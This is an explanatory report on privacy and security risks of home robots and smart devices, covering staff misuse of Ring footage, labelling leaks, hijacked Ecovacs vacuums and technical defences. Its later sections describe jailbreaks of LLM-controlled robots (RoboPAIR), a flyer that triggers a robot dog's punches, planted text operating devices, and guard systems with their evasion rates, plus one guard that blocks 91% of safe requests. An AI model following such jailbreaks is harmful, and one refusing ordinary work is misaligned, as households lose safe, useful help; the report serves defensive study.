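Recordings from homes have also reached strangers without anyone hacking or tricking a device. Employees watched them, contractors labelled them to train AI models, companies kept them after customers asked for them to be deleted, and investigators obtained them with a warrant. Much of the best evidence concerns Amazon's security cameras and smart speakers, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought cases over both in 2023.

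### Employees with access to every video

Ring, which Amazon bought in February 2018, makes video doorbells and security cameras. Many customers put its indoor cameras in bedrooms and nurseries. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), until September 2017 Ring gave every employee and hundreds of Ukraine-based contractors access to every customer's videos, whether or not their work required it. Ring stored the videos unencrypted, and until July 2017 staff could freely download and share them.

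Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings from cameras belonging to at least 81 women. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and often spent an hour or more a day watching. When a colleague reported him, her supervisor first told her that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor did not take the report further until noticing that the man watched only "pretty girls", after which Ring dismissed him.

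Ring restricted access in stages, but the FTC alleges that misuse continued.

| Period | Who could view customers' videos | What the FTC alleges happened |
|---|---|---|
| Until September 2017 | All employees and hundreds of contractors | An employee watched the videos of at least 81 women |
| September 2017 to February 2018 | Customer service agents with the customer's consent, and hundreds of other staff and contractors without it | An employee watched a female colleague's videos |
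| February 2018 to February 2019 | Engineers only if they had a business need | A contractor built an unauthorised route into Ring's systems, and an employee told a customer's ex-husband about the customer's recordings |
| From February 2019 | Most staff only with the customer's consent | Until September 2019, according to a whistleblower, an employee spied on people through Ring devices he had given them |

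The FTC says Ring learned of these incidents only because people reported them. Ring had no adequate way of detecting improper access before February 2019, so it cannot tell how many others there were.

Ring settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations, and no court has ruled on whether they are true. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), which a court entered on 16 June 2023, required Ring to pay $5.8 million for refunds. The FTC later sent out 117,044 payments totalling more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each.

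The order's other requirements last for 20 years. Staff may watch a customer's recordings only for a few listed reasons, such as a legal demand, an investigation of suspected crime or the customer's express consent. Agreeing to general terms of use does not count as consent. Ring must also log every time an employee or contractor opens a recording, encrypt stored recordings and have an outside assessor review its programme every two years.

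Tesla, which is developing the Optimus humanoid, has faced a similar accusation, though the evidence comes from journalists rather than a regulator. In April 2023 Reuters reported that between 2019 and 2022 groups of Tesla employees had shared videos and images from customers' cars on an internal messaging system. Reuters based this on interviews with nine former employees, one of whom said staff could see inside people's garages.

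Staff with this kind of access could see more through a robot than through a doorbell or a parked car, because the robot moves from room to room.

### Contractors who label images

A robot vacuum learns to recognise a sock from many pictures in which someone has marked the sock. The maker can hire a labelling company, whose workers outline and name each object in a picture. The workers have to see the picture, and they also see anyone in it unless the maker hides people first.

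In 2020 workers in Venezuela labelled pictures from test Roombas for the maker, iRobot, through the San Francisco company Scale AI. According to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), the workers posted at least 15 of the pictures in social media groups where they discussed their work. One showed a woman on the toilet and another showed a child. According to an excerpt from the magazine's earlier investigation on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a labeller had covered the woman's face with a black circle, but nobody had hidden any faces in the other pictures.

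iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the pictures. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, replied that they came from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. He added that the company needed such images to train its software.

Nearly a dozen testers then contacted the magazine to dispute that they had agreed to this. They shared an agreement that test users signed between 2019 and 2022. It allowed iRobot to use text, video, images and audio for "machine learning and object detection", but did not mention that people would look at the images. iRobot replied that tests involving labelling had additional terms. It had earlier refused to show the magazine the agreements covering the 15 pictures, citing legal reasons, so outsiders cannot check what those testers signed.

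iRobot's claim that no customer's pictures leaked stands, since nobody has produced evidence against it. Its argument about consent is weaker. Even a tester who knew that people would label the pictures had not agreed to let a worker copy and post them. One tester who works in IT thought iRobot had been open about collecting the data and noted that the robot carried a sticker saying that it was recording. He still objected that a contractor had been able to export the pictures. The tester's signature also had to cover everyone else in the home. iRobot's agreement encouraged testers to keep children out of the rooms where the robot worked, which is difficult to do for weeks in a family home.

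Good security tests of the vacuums would not have revealed the problem, because the pictures leaked through a supplier. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* notes that Consumer Reports named iRobot's vacuums the most private and secure it had reviewed in 2021. A security company that Mozilla hired in 2022 found no issues in a Roomba i3. These results may have been correct for the vacuums customers bought.

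The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Ecovacs trained its AI models on recordings from ordinary customers' homes. The company had told MIT Technology Review in 2022 that the source of its training data was "confidential". It is unclear how many people see these recordings, or whether Ecovacs employs outside labellers.

### Recordings that companies kept or reused

Amazon's smart speakers save a recording and a written transcript of each request. The FTC alleged in a complaint that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion, and that even then it failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. According to the complaint, Amazon also kept some users' location data after promising that they could delete it, and repeatedly failed to fix the problem after discovering it.

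Amazon said that it kept children's recordings to respond to commands, to let parents review them and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The FTC objected in particular to keeping them to improve speech recognition. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children.

Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. A court order entered in July 2023 requires the company to delete children's profiles unused for 18 months, unless a parent wants to keep them. Amazon may not use voice or location data to create or improve products after a customer asks for the data to be deleted.

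Deleting a recording does not change a model that has already been trained on it. The Ring order therefore required Ring to destroy models and algorithms it had developed from recordings that were collected before March 2018 and reviewed by staff or contractors. Ring could keep a model only if its chief executive swore that destroying it was technically infeasible. The order also covered face embeddings, which are sets of numbers that software calculates from a face to recognise the person.

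Among home robot makers, Ecovacs again comes closest to the Alexa case. The ABC found that Ecovacs's privacy policy allowed the company to keep and use recordings that owners had deleted through the app. Ecovacs therefore had not broken a written promise, whereas the FTC accused Amazon of doing so, but owners who pressed "delete" would probably not have expected the company to keep and use their recordings.

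### Footage recovered for investigators

On 10 February 2026 the FBI released Google Nest camera video of a masked, armed person at the front door of Nancy Guthrie, an 84-year-old woman who had disappeared from her home in Arizona. The county sheriff had said that no video was available because the camera had gone offline and Guthrie had no subscription.

Investigators sent Google a search warrant, and its engineers needed several days to recover the video, according to one unnamed person familiar with the investigation cited in *How Google played a key role in recovering the video from Nancy* (Gold and Stelter, 2026). FBI director Kash Patel said publicly that the video came from "residual data located in backend systems".

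Google lets customers without a subscription see about three hours of video clips. According to Android Authority's *Nest Cam footage recovered in kidnap case sparks privacy fears*, that limit applies only to what the customer can see, and Google does not publish how long the data stays on its servers. Nest warns in its privacy information that deleted data may remain in backups, or be kept longer if the law requires it.

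A deleted video can survive because deletion usually only marks its storage space as free, and the data stays there until the system overwrites it. Cybersecurity expert Alex Stamos told CBS News that files could remain for days (*Cybersecurity experts explain how surveillance footage of Nancy Guthrie's home was recovered*). Cloud video also passes through many servers that compress or convert it, and any of them may hold a leftover copy.

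Patrick Jackson of the privacy company Disconnect suggested to CBS that Google might deliberately keep video for longer when a camera detects tampering. This is speculation. The way cloud storage normally works is enough to explain the recovery, and would also explain why speed mattered. *Nancy Guthrie case* (Moorman, 2026) reports that Patel later said investigators might have lost valuable doorbell footage because of delays in involving the FBI.

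Guthrie's camera had sent Google video that she could no longer have viewed herself, although the recovery was not a leak and few people would object to Google helping to find a kidnapped woman. *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie's smart camera was disconnected* (Riddle and Liedtke, 2026) quotes Google's policy that customers "may not see a visual indicator" while a camera sends footage to its servers.

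Michelle Dahl, a privacy lawyer, told Riddle and Liedtke that many camera companies' terms require a warrant or the owner's consent before the company gives footage to the police. She added that under some terms the company owns the recordings and can share them at its discretion. She did not know whether this applied to Nest.

The same methods could recover robot video that had passed through the maker's servers, and a robot maker may also hold a floor plan and a cleaning history. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a Reddit user who feared that police could go further with a humanoid, using a warrant to make a 1X operator search an empty house through the owner's NEO. There is no sign that this has happened. Such a demand would also require the company to collect new evidence instead of handing over recordings it already had.

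### What NEO's remote operators see

1X's remote help for its NEO robot is called Expert Mode. The owner books a session for a chore NEO has not learned and approves the operator's access by voice or phone. According to SMARTmania, the operator works for 1X in the United States and sees the home from about adult eye level. Owners can also steer the robot themselves with a virtual-reality headset.

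1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and lets owners mark rooms that its NEO robot may not enter. Blurring a person does not hide the letters on the table, and an owner who marks the bathroom as off limits has to clean it without the robot. 1X never receives the faces if NEO blurs the picture before sending it, but the company could still hold a clear copy if its servers do the blurring.

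Each session also helps train NEO's AI model. Homes are more useful for this than factories because every home has different objects in different places. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes privacy as a sliding scale of permissions, with NEO working better the more data its owner shares.

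1X's statements on whether owners must share home data are hard to reconcile. According to The Jerusalem Post, Børnich said the company would ask everyone who pre-ordered NEO to agree that operators could look into their home and collect training data. 1X also says that owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot, and that it does not sell their data or use it to build profiles of them. The agreement and the opt-out can be compatible if owners who opt out can still use the robot for chores it already does alone. It is unclear whether they could also book an operator without the session becoming training data.

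Journalists have seen operators steer NEO, as 1X says they do, but there seems to be no public independent test of the approval step, the blurring, the no-go zones or the opt-out. A tester could try to start a session without the owner's approval and examine what the robot sends during sessions. Owners cannot easily check these features themselves because they do not see the operator's screen.

1X has been open about using remote operators. According to BGR, Unitree has also told customers that most tasks will need remote control while its robots learn. When Tesla showed its Optimus robots serving drinks at an event in October 2024, people were partly controlling them remotely, but Elon Musk did not mention this on stage.

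Openness does not stop employees from misusing data, however. Ring's handbook prohibited misuse of customers' data, and its staff had to sign an agreement not to misuse it, but the FTC alleges that the company had no technical means of detecting violations. If owners could read logs of every NEO session, they would have stronger evidence than a promise.

### Home maps after a bankruptcy

A maker can also lose control of its business. iRobot filed for bankruptcy on 14 December 2025, and a court confirmed its restructuring plan on 22 January 2026, according to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*. The next day Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured Roombas and had lent iRobot money, exchanged the debt iRobot owed it for all of iRobot's shares.

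iRobot still exists as a company, so the sale did not require it to hand its customer records to anyone. The concern is whether the new owner can see them. iRobot (2026) announced that a separate American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, would be responsible for protecting US consumer data. The subsidiary has its own chief executive, a US-based data security officer and an independent board of US citizens. Android Authority's *What to expect next for your Roomba (and its data)* (2026) reports that iRobot Safe will maintain the user data.

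This is a stronger safeguard than a statement in a privacy policy because named people have a duty to refuse improper requests. But the description is iRobot's own, and Picea owns the whole group, including the subsidiary. The announcement refers to "consumer data" in general and does not mention floor plans, how long iRobot will keep them, or whether engineers outside the subsidiary need access to keep the vacuums working.

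Two other outcomes could have been worse for owners. If iRobot had closed and sold its assets, a buyer might have wanted the customer data as well as the brand. If it had switched off its servers, owners would have lost the app and its option to delete their maps, without knowing what happened to the stored copies. Newer companies such as 1X have not yet been in this position.

### What a maker's record says about its robots

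A company that mishandled recordings from cameras or speakers may do the same with a robot's recordings, because the same pressures apply. The FTC alleges that Ring's managers ignored security when they thought it would slow growth, and that Amazon kept children's voice recordings partly because they were useful for training. Humanoid makers are also growing fast and need recordings from homes to improve their models. The inference is strongest when the robot uses the same accounts, servers and staff as the earlier product.

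A company's past conduct is weaker evidence when the people in charge have changed. Amazon did not own Ring when a Ring employee spied on 81 women, so that episode is little evidence of how Amazon would run a robot business. The incidents after the purchase are more relevant, as is the Alexa case, which concerned Amazon directly. Both cases ended in settlements, and the events behind the Ring complaint are more than six years old.

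A company's clean record is weak evidence that it protects home recordings. Ring learned of its employees' spying from their colleagues and a whistleblower, and the iRobot pictures became known because someone gave them to a magazine. A company with equally poor controls would look trustworthy if nobody inside it spoke up. DJI had no comparable scandal over home recordings when it launched the Romo with a flaw that exposed thousands of homes.

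#### Whether large companies are safer

Defenders of large technology firms can point out that these firms have more security staff than robot makers, pay researchers to report flaws and face more attention from regulators and the press. Google changed Gemini after researchers reported the calendar attack, while SharkNinja took 131 days to close a flaw that let outsiders control its vacuums.

Ring, by contrast, was slow to protect its customers' accounts. Attackers logged in with passwords stolen from other websites, which worked when customers had reused them. The FTC says that Ring suffered several such attacks in 2017 and 2018 and received four reports of the weakness through its reward programme between September 2017 and April 2019. Ring did not offer two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, until May 2019, and fewer than 2%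 of customers turned it on that year. Between January 2019 and March 2020, when Amazon already owned Ring, attackers compromised the devices of more than 55,000 US customers.

These cases are too few to show whether large firms are faster on average. Speed matters less for staff access, because there is no flaw to patch. The company has to let fewer people watch footage and enforce that limit. According to the FTC, Ring tightened its access rules in February 2018 while improving its security to attract a buyer.

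The argument about scrutiny is stronger because Ring must undergo outside assessments until 2043, a requirement few robot makers face. Its cameras may therefore now be safer than those of a competitor that no regulator has investigated. But the order applies only to Ring's home security cameras and related services. It probably wouldn't cover a robot from another part of Amazon, although the Alexa order's rules on voice recordings might apply if the robot used Alexa.

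## Recorded abuse and the likelihood of each attack

Researchers have taken control of many home robots, but nearly always their own or those of people who had agreed to it. There are far fewer recorded cases of outsiders using a robot against the people who live with it. The clearest come from one week in May 2024, when strangers hijacked at least three Ecovacs robot vacuums in American homes.

### The Ecovacs hijackings

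Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television when his Deebot X2 began to sound like a broken-up radio signal, with snippets of a voice. *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*, a Tom's Guide summary of an investigation by the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that he opened the Ecovacs app and saw a stranger using the live camera and remote control. He changed his password and restarted the robot. According to heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers*, he thought it was a glitch and sat down again beside his wife and 13-year-old son. The robot soon moved again, and a voice shouted racist abuse at the family.

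Swenson thought the voice was a teenager's. He switched the robot off and put it in the garage. The robot had been on the same floor as the main bedroom, where his youngest children take showers, and he worried about what it could have filmed. He was glad the intruder had been loud, because a quiet one could have watched the family without their knowing.

On the same day, 24 May according to Android Authority, another X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles while someone shouted abuse through its speaker. Five days later, someone shouted racial slurs through an X2 in El Paso, Texas, late at night until the owner unplugged the robot. The ABC could not determine how many other vacuums the intruders had accessed.

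#### How the intruders got in

Ecovacs blames credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites. Attackers had used the same method against Ring's customers. In a statement quoted in Deccan Herald's *Robot vacuums hacked across US cities*, the company said that it had investigated at the end of May 2024 and found 90 times the usual daily number of login attempts, all from one IP address, which it blocked. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had obtained passwords by breaching its own systems. Global News' *Hacked U.S. robot vacuums are yelling racial slurs, chasing pets* paraphrased this as no evidence that anyone had hacked an owner's account, a broader claim than the company made.

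The explanation is plausible, and a single IP address would fit Swenson's guess that one person was jumping from device to device. But the figure of 90 refers to attempted logins, not successful ones, and does not link that address to the three homes.

A stolen password alone should not have given intruders access to the video or the remote control, because a four-digit PIN was supposed to protect both, according to Malwarebytes' *Robot vacuum cleaners hacked to spy on, insult owners* (2024). But Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had shown at a hacker conference in Hamburg in December 2023 that only the app checked the PIN, which made it easy to bypass. A stolen password combined with this flaw would explain how the intruders used the camera and drove the robots, though nobody has proved that they exploited the flaw.

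It is also unclear how the intruder got back in after Swenson changed his password. Ecovacs's servers may have kept accepting a login token issued under the old password. Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked* describes how an attacker could also intercept a token while the owner uses the app on an insecure network. The hijackings happened three months before the August 2024 talk by Giese and Luedtke that Kaspersky suggests inspired them. The Bluetooth flaw that the ABC had tested is an unlikely route, because the homes were in three different states.

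#### The repair

By October 2024 Ecovacs had told the ABC that it had resolved the PIN flaw, but Giese said the fix was insufficient. In an advisory dated 17 December, *Insufficient PIN Validation for Live Video Feed Access in App* (2024), the company confirmed that the flaw exposed live video from its vacuums and lawn mowers, and credited the two researchers. It said that version 3.0.2 of the app, together with a server change, fixes the problem. The advisory does not date the server change, so it doesn't show whether Giese was right in October.

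Reports also differ on what Ecovacs told its customers. According to heise online, it emailed them asking them to change their PINs, while Malwarebytes reports the email was about passwords. A new PIN would have helped little while only the app checked it. Swenson says nobody at Ecovacs mentioned the PIN flaw to him, although he asked whether the same thing had happened to others. Customer service at first did not believe him and repeatedly asked for video evidence.

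### The reports from Russia

In February 2026 Russian news sites reported that criminals had learned to hack robot vacuums. The reports were based on an interview that Sergei Zolotukhin of the cybersecurity company F6 gave to the news agency RIA Novosti. According to ПРАЙМ's *Эксперт рассказал, как хакеры научились взламывать умные пылесосы* (2026) ("Expert explains how hackers learned to break into smart vacuums"), he said that such hacking had long been a reality. An attacker could exploit a router flaw or guess the Wi-Fi password, reach every device on the network, and use the data for blackmail. The vacuum would probably keep cleaning, so the owner would notice nothing.

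Zolotukhin did not name a victim, town, date or model. РИАМО published the same interview as *Хакеры научились взламывать умные пылесосы россиян* ("Hackers have learned to break into Russians' smart vacuums"), a headline that makes a general warning look like news of attacks in Russia.

Vladimir Zykov, who edits a Russian technology publication, gave further warnings in Амител's *Что злоумышленники узнают через робот-пылесос?* (2026), published in October. He said an intruder might steer a vacuum towards a safe or learn when a flat is empty, but he too cited no case. In April, Gazeta.ru's *Эксперт объяснил, что будет, если злоумышленники взломают робот-пылесос* (2026) had quoted him as saying that stories of mass streaming from vacuums were probably exaggerated, and that such leaks mostly come from ordinary internet cameras.

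Some Russian owners may have had an intruder without knowing it, but these reports are not evidence that any did.

### What a database of flaws counts

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

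| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker could use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws that an attacker could use over a network without a login or any action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's own judgment | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

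Only eight of the 1,134 flaws required someone to touch the hardware. For AI software, the share with a confirmed fix was 90%.

The 79.1% describes where an attacker could be standing and does not measure how many attackers there are. The group stresses that its safety ratings do not record proven attacks. Most of the records are not specific to robots, and the 255 that are can include machines no household owns. Modern Robotics & A.I. discusses three flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix for them.

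A count of recorded flaws depends heavily on which products researchers choose to examine. A cheap, popular robot attracts more researchers, so it may have more recorded flaws than a less secure one that nobody has examined. A single flaw may affect a few laboratory machines or a million vacuums. A flaw with no confirmed repair may already have been fixed, because a maker can update its servers without announcing it.

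A flaw that affects more robots does not necessarily lead to more reported victims. The Ecovacs PIN flaw was public five months before the hijackings and may have helped cause them. The Shark flaw affected a much larger fleet, but nobody has reported a victim.

VicOne, a security company that helped to build the database, has an interest in the subject. The researchers behind VicOne's laboratory organise the community's events, according to the community's entry on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions. In a 2026 press release, VicOne said the laboratory had tracked more than 20 public "incidents and vulnerability disclosures" in robots and similar machines over 18 months. Even that much smaller total mixes attacks with research findings.

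### Tests of several products

Testers who choose products in advance avoid part of this problem, because they also report the ones that pass. In 2025 the Korea Consumer Agency took this approach with six robot vacuums sold in South Korea. Weak authentication in the Narwal, Dreame and Ecovacs models could have let outsiders see photographs taken in the home or switch on the camera. The Samsung and LG models did comparatively well. Six products are too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are among all robot vacuums, and the agency did not look for people who had been attacked.

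Robots had similar problems long before they had language models. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) describes the security company's 2017 study, which found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots. The robots' makers included SoftBank and UBTECH, which sold humanoids, and Universal Robots, which sells factory arms, so the average of about four flaws per robot is only a rough guide to what a household might have bought.

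### Whether AI tools make attacks easier

Breaking into a robot used to require a lot of patience and knowledge of embedded computers and radio protocols. The best evidence that this has changed is still the DJI Romo case, in which an owner who was not a security professional used an AI coding assistant to work out how the app communicated with DJI's servers.

TechRadar's *Bluetooth flaw in Elecbrakes trailer controllers lets nearby attackers trigger brakes* describes how two professionals, Patrick Forck and Jeremy McCarthy, used Anthropic's Claude to analyse the Android app for a trailer brake controller. McCarthy also used it to build a browser tool that sends commands over Bluetooth. The controller accepted these commands without pairing or authentication, much as Unitree's robots did during set-up. Even with Claude's help, the investigation took about 10 months.

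Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's own researchers had Claude search a body of code, where it found 11 of 21 known logic bugs without hints. Logic bugs make a program do the wrong thing without crashing. A server that doesn't check who owns a robot has a similar flaw, so the result is relevant to home robots. However, outsiders rarely have the source code of a maker's servers, and makers can run the same tools on their own code before release.

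AI probably helps attackers most with server flaws, which one person can exploit from a desk. It helps much less with a Bluetooth attack, and hardly at all with a burglary that depends on a robot turning a stiff latch.

### What burglars do now

Police in the United States recorded about 1.1 million burglaries in 2019, according to the FBI's national figures. Burglars used force to get in in 55.7% of them, got in without force in 37.8%, and tried but failed to force their way in in the other 6.5%. About 63% of the burglaries were at homes and the rest at other buildings, such as shops and offices.

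More than a third of burglars needed no tools, often because someone had left a door or window unlocked. Most of the others broke something to get in, which takes seconds and no preparation. A burglar who wanted a robot to open the door would need a vulnerable robot in the right house, a way to take control of it, and a lock it happened to be able to open. Copying a key from a robot's camera picture would take just as much work.

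The figures can't rule out that it has happened, because they have no category for hacked devices and a copied key may leave no mark for the police to find. A quiet entry could be worth the effort to someone who has chosen a particular victim, such as a stalker or a thief after one valuable object. A burglar who would accept any house in the street can more easily enter an unlocked one.

### The attacks ranked by evidence

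The table places each attack at the highest level that the public evidence supports.

| Level of evidence | Attack | Strongest case |
|---|---|---|
| Abused in practice | A stranger gets into a robot remotely, then watches, talks and drives | Ecovacs vacuums in three US homes |
| Abused in practice | Staff or contractors look at or share home recordings | Ring's cameras, iRobot's test vacuums |
| Demonstrated on products | A customer's credential opens other people's robots | DJI Romo, Shark, Yarbo |
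| Demonstrated on products | Someone nearby takes over a robot by Bluetooth | Ecovacs, Unitree |
| Demonstrated on products | A spoken sentence gives root access | Unitree humanoid on stage |
| Demonstrated on products | Planted text operates devices in the home | Gemini and motorised windows, without a robot |
| Demonstrated in a laboratory | A printed sign or pattern changes what a robot does | Robotic car, robot arms, robot dog |
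| Demonstrated in a laboratory | A vacuum's laser picks up speech | Roborock vacuum with an added circuit |
| Demonstrated in a laboratory, in separate parts | A robot's camera supplies the picture for a copied key | Toy robots filmed keys; another team decoded photographs of keys |
| Conjectured | A hijacked or tricked robot opens the front door to a burglar | No complete demonstration |
| Conjectured | A burglar uses a robot's data to find an empty house | No recorded case |

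VicOne's laboratory demonstrated the robot dog attack at a Taiwanese security conference, as iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reported in June 2026. The laboratory had trained the dog's VLA to strike a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart shape when it saw a smiling woman. A researcher then laid a flyer with bold text about combat readiness over the picture of the woman, and the dog threw punches. The laboratory had built this robot to act on pictures, and there would be less reason to design a household robot that way.

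An attack with a higher level of evidence is not necessarily a greater risk to a particular home. A takeover of a Unitree humanoid ranks above key copying, but few families own that robot. Server flaws may belong a level higher, because DJI told The Verge that it had traced some intrusions and could not attribute a handful of them to researchers.

Quiet spying is probably more common than recorded cases suggest. Kaspersky notes that owners may never learn that someone is watching, and Swenson's family found out only because the intruder misbehaved. Attacks by people the owner knows are probably underrecorded for the same reason. A former partner who still has the app login does not need to exploit any flaw, and their access would look like ordinary use on the maker's servers.

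## Technical and legal protections

An ownership check on the server would have kept Azdoufal and tokay0 out of other people's robot vacuums, but it would not stop a former partner who still has the app login. Other protections have similar limits. The maker has to build in the most effective ones, but households can add some, and European and British law now requires a few.

### What makers can build in

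*Security and Privacy in Virtual and Robotic Assistive Systems* (Elsayed, 2026) describes four boundaries where a maker has to enforce security: between the user and the device, between the device and the cloud, along the chain from sensors to motors, and at the links to other companies' services. Most known flaws in home robots have been at the first two.

Each time someone requests a robot's video, map or controls, the server can check who owns the robot and reject everyone else. These checks do not protect against stolen passwords, shared logins or the maker's staff, whose access needs to be limited separately and logged.

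If each robot has its own key, a key extracted from one robot does not open the others. Unique keys would have blocked the first step of UniPwn, and a password taken from one Yarbo mower or Ebo Air would not have worked on another. But unique keys only work if the server also checks ownership, as the Unitree G1 and the second Shark vacuum showed.

Signed updates stop an attacker from installing altered firmware. The maker uses a private key to calculate a signature for each firmware file, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key before installing the file. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed. UniPwn would have got round this, because it ran commands inside Unitree's genuine firmware. Detecting a program that an intruder has hidden in the start-up routine also requires secure boot, in which the robot verifies its software every time it starts.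 Neither measure helps if someone steals the maker's private key. Both can prevent owners from replacing the maker's software with their own, which some vacuum owners do to keep their data at home.

Pictures that are processed on the robot and never leave it can't leak from a server or reach a labelling contractor, and the maker has no copy to hand to the police. An intruder with root access to the robot can still read them, and many AI models are too large for a robot's computer. CIIRC recommends that organisations using a G1 run speech recognition and AI models on a separate computer in the same isolated part of the network as the robot. A household could do this too, but it would have to buy and maintain the computer, and the robot's maker would have to allow it.

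A shutter the owner slides over the lens, or a switch that cuts power to the microphone, protects against even an intruder with root access. The switch has to physically break the circuit, because an intruder can reverse a software setting. A camera-guided vacuum can't steer with its shutter closed, so the owner has to open the shutter for every clean. Closing the shutter leaves other sensors running, such as the laser that the LidarPhone attack used to pick up speech.

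Some makers could use cameras that discard detail before storing anything. A vacuum needs to detect an obstacle 20 cm ahead, but it doesn't need to read the letter lying there. If software blurs each frame after capture, an intruder with root access may be able to read the original, so a sensor or lens that never captures the detail is safer. For example, a camera with a 90-degree view covers a width of 500 mm at a distance of 25 cm. If its images are 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers 0.78 mm of a key at that distance. That is about two depth steps on a Schlage key, too coarse to read the key's code from a single picture. Such a camera could still show whether anyone is at home, and it would be a poor one for checking on a pet.

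### Guard systems for robots that use language models

A guard system is a separate program that inspects what a robot's AI model is about to do and can stop it. Some of the researchers behind the RoboPAIR jailbreak published one called RoboGuard in March 2025. According to Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, it works in two stages, which break down into four steps:

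1. The robot's designer writes safety rules in ordinary language and describes the functions the robot can use. In the tests there were three rules, which were to respect privacy, to harm nobody and to avoid hazardous areas.
2. While the robot is working, a second LLM reads the rules and the robot's current map of places, objects and people. It never receives the user's words, so a jailbreak cannot reach it directly.
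3. The second LLM reasons through each rule and translates it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what a system must always, never or eventually do. If a person is standing in one area, the result might be "never go to that area".
4. An ordinary program turns these statements into a set of allowed and forbidden states and follows the robot's plan through them one action at a time. If the plan ends in an allowed state, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the program replaces it with one that obeys the statements.

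The program in step 4 contains no AI model, so no prompt can make it allow an exception. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that its output always satisfies the statements from step 3. The proof doesn't cover whether those are the right statements, and RoboGuard failed when they weren't. In some tests, for example, the second LLM had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon.

The researchers tested seven harmful tasks, each phrased in ten ways, in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for 210 trials per attack. Jailbreaks written by RoboPAIR made the robot carry out harmful plans 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when RoboPAIR had access to the guard's inner workings and could adapt its prompts. RoboGuard did not stop the robot from completing any of ten safe tasks. On a real Jackal robot, all 35 jailbreak attempts succeeded without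 RoboGuard and none did with it, although with so few attempts the true success rate could be as high as about 8%.

RoboGuard depends on an accurate map. If the robot fails to detect a person, the second LLM has no basis for forbidding the area where they are standing. An attacker could therefore try to fool the camera instead of the language model, for example with a printed pattern. RoboGuard also relies on the reasoning in step 3, and removing it raised the success rate of attacks from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of tests.

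#### Later guard systems and an independent comparison

Researchers have since developed many similar systems. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes SafePlan, which screens the request, writes conditions that must hold before and after each step, and checks the plan against them. It also describes VLSA, a system for VLAs that overrides movements that would cause a collision. A collision check would not stop a robot from unlocking a door, because the robot can do that without hitting anything.

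*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., October 2026) compared six guard systems on the same simulated household robot, using 300 harmful requests disguised with five kinds of jailbreak and 300 safe ones. The table shows results with GPT-4o as the planner. The last column gives the average time for safe requests compared with an unguarded robot.

| Guard system | When it checks | Harm carried out under attack | Relative time |
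|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | 1 |
| AgentSpec | Before each action | 35.6% | 1.03 |
| RoboGuard | After planning | 23.9% | 2.77 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | Before planning | 20.1% | About 1 |
| EMBGuard, text only | Before planning | 19.7% | 0.96 |
| MADRA | Before planning | 13.4% | 2.67 |
| RoboSafe | Before each action | 5.8% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe was the most effective guard, but it blocked 91% of safe requests. The robot completed only 11.3% of its safe tasks with it, compared with 64.8% without a guard. A household would soon switch off a guard like RoboSafe, at least in the form tested. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules, blocked only 3.4% of safe requests but stopped the least harm.

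RoboGuard did much worse here than in its own tests. The harmful tasks were different and included starting fires and causing electric shocks, so the three original rules may have fitted them less well. Wang and colleagues found that it did not intervene at all in 82% of attacks, yet it halved the harm. They credit its ability to make the robot revise a plan. This is hard to reconcile with their figures unless they counted some revised plans as missed attacks, because making the robot revise a plan is itself an intervention.

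Guard models missed more attacks when they received the robot's camera picture as well as the text. Llama Guard, for example, missed 40% of attacks when it checked the request alone and 54% when it also received the picture. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary household objects in the picture make a harmful request seem safer.

All these results come from a simulator, and GPT-4o is an old model. The guards ranked in the same order with a newer planner, DeepSeek-V3.2, which suggests that the trade-off between blocking harm and allowing useful work does not depend on one model.

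### Why a door lock needs a check outside the model

A guard that stops 95% of attacks would be among the best in the table. But someone trying to get a door unlocked can usually try again, as with a jailbreak. Against such a guard, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

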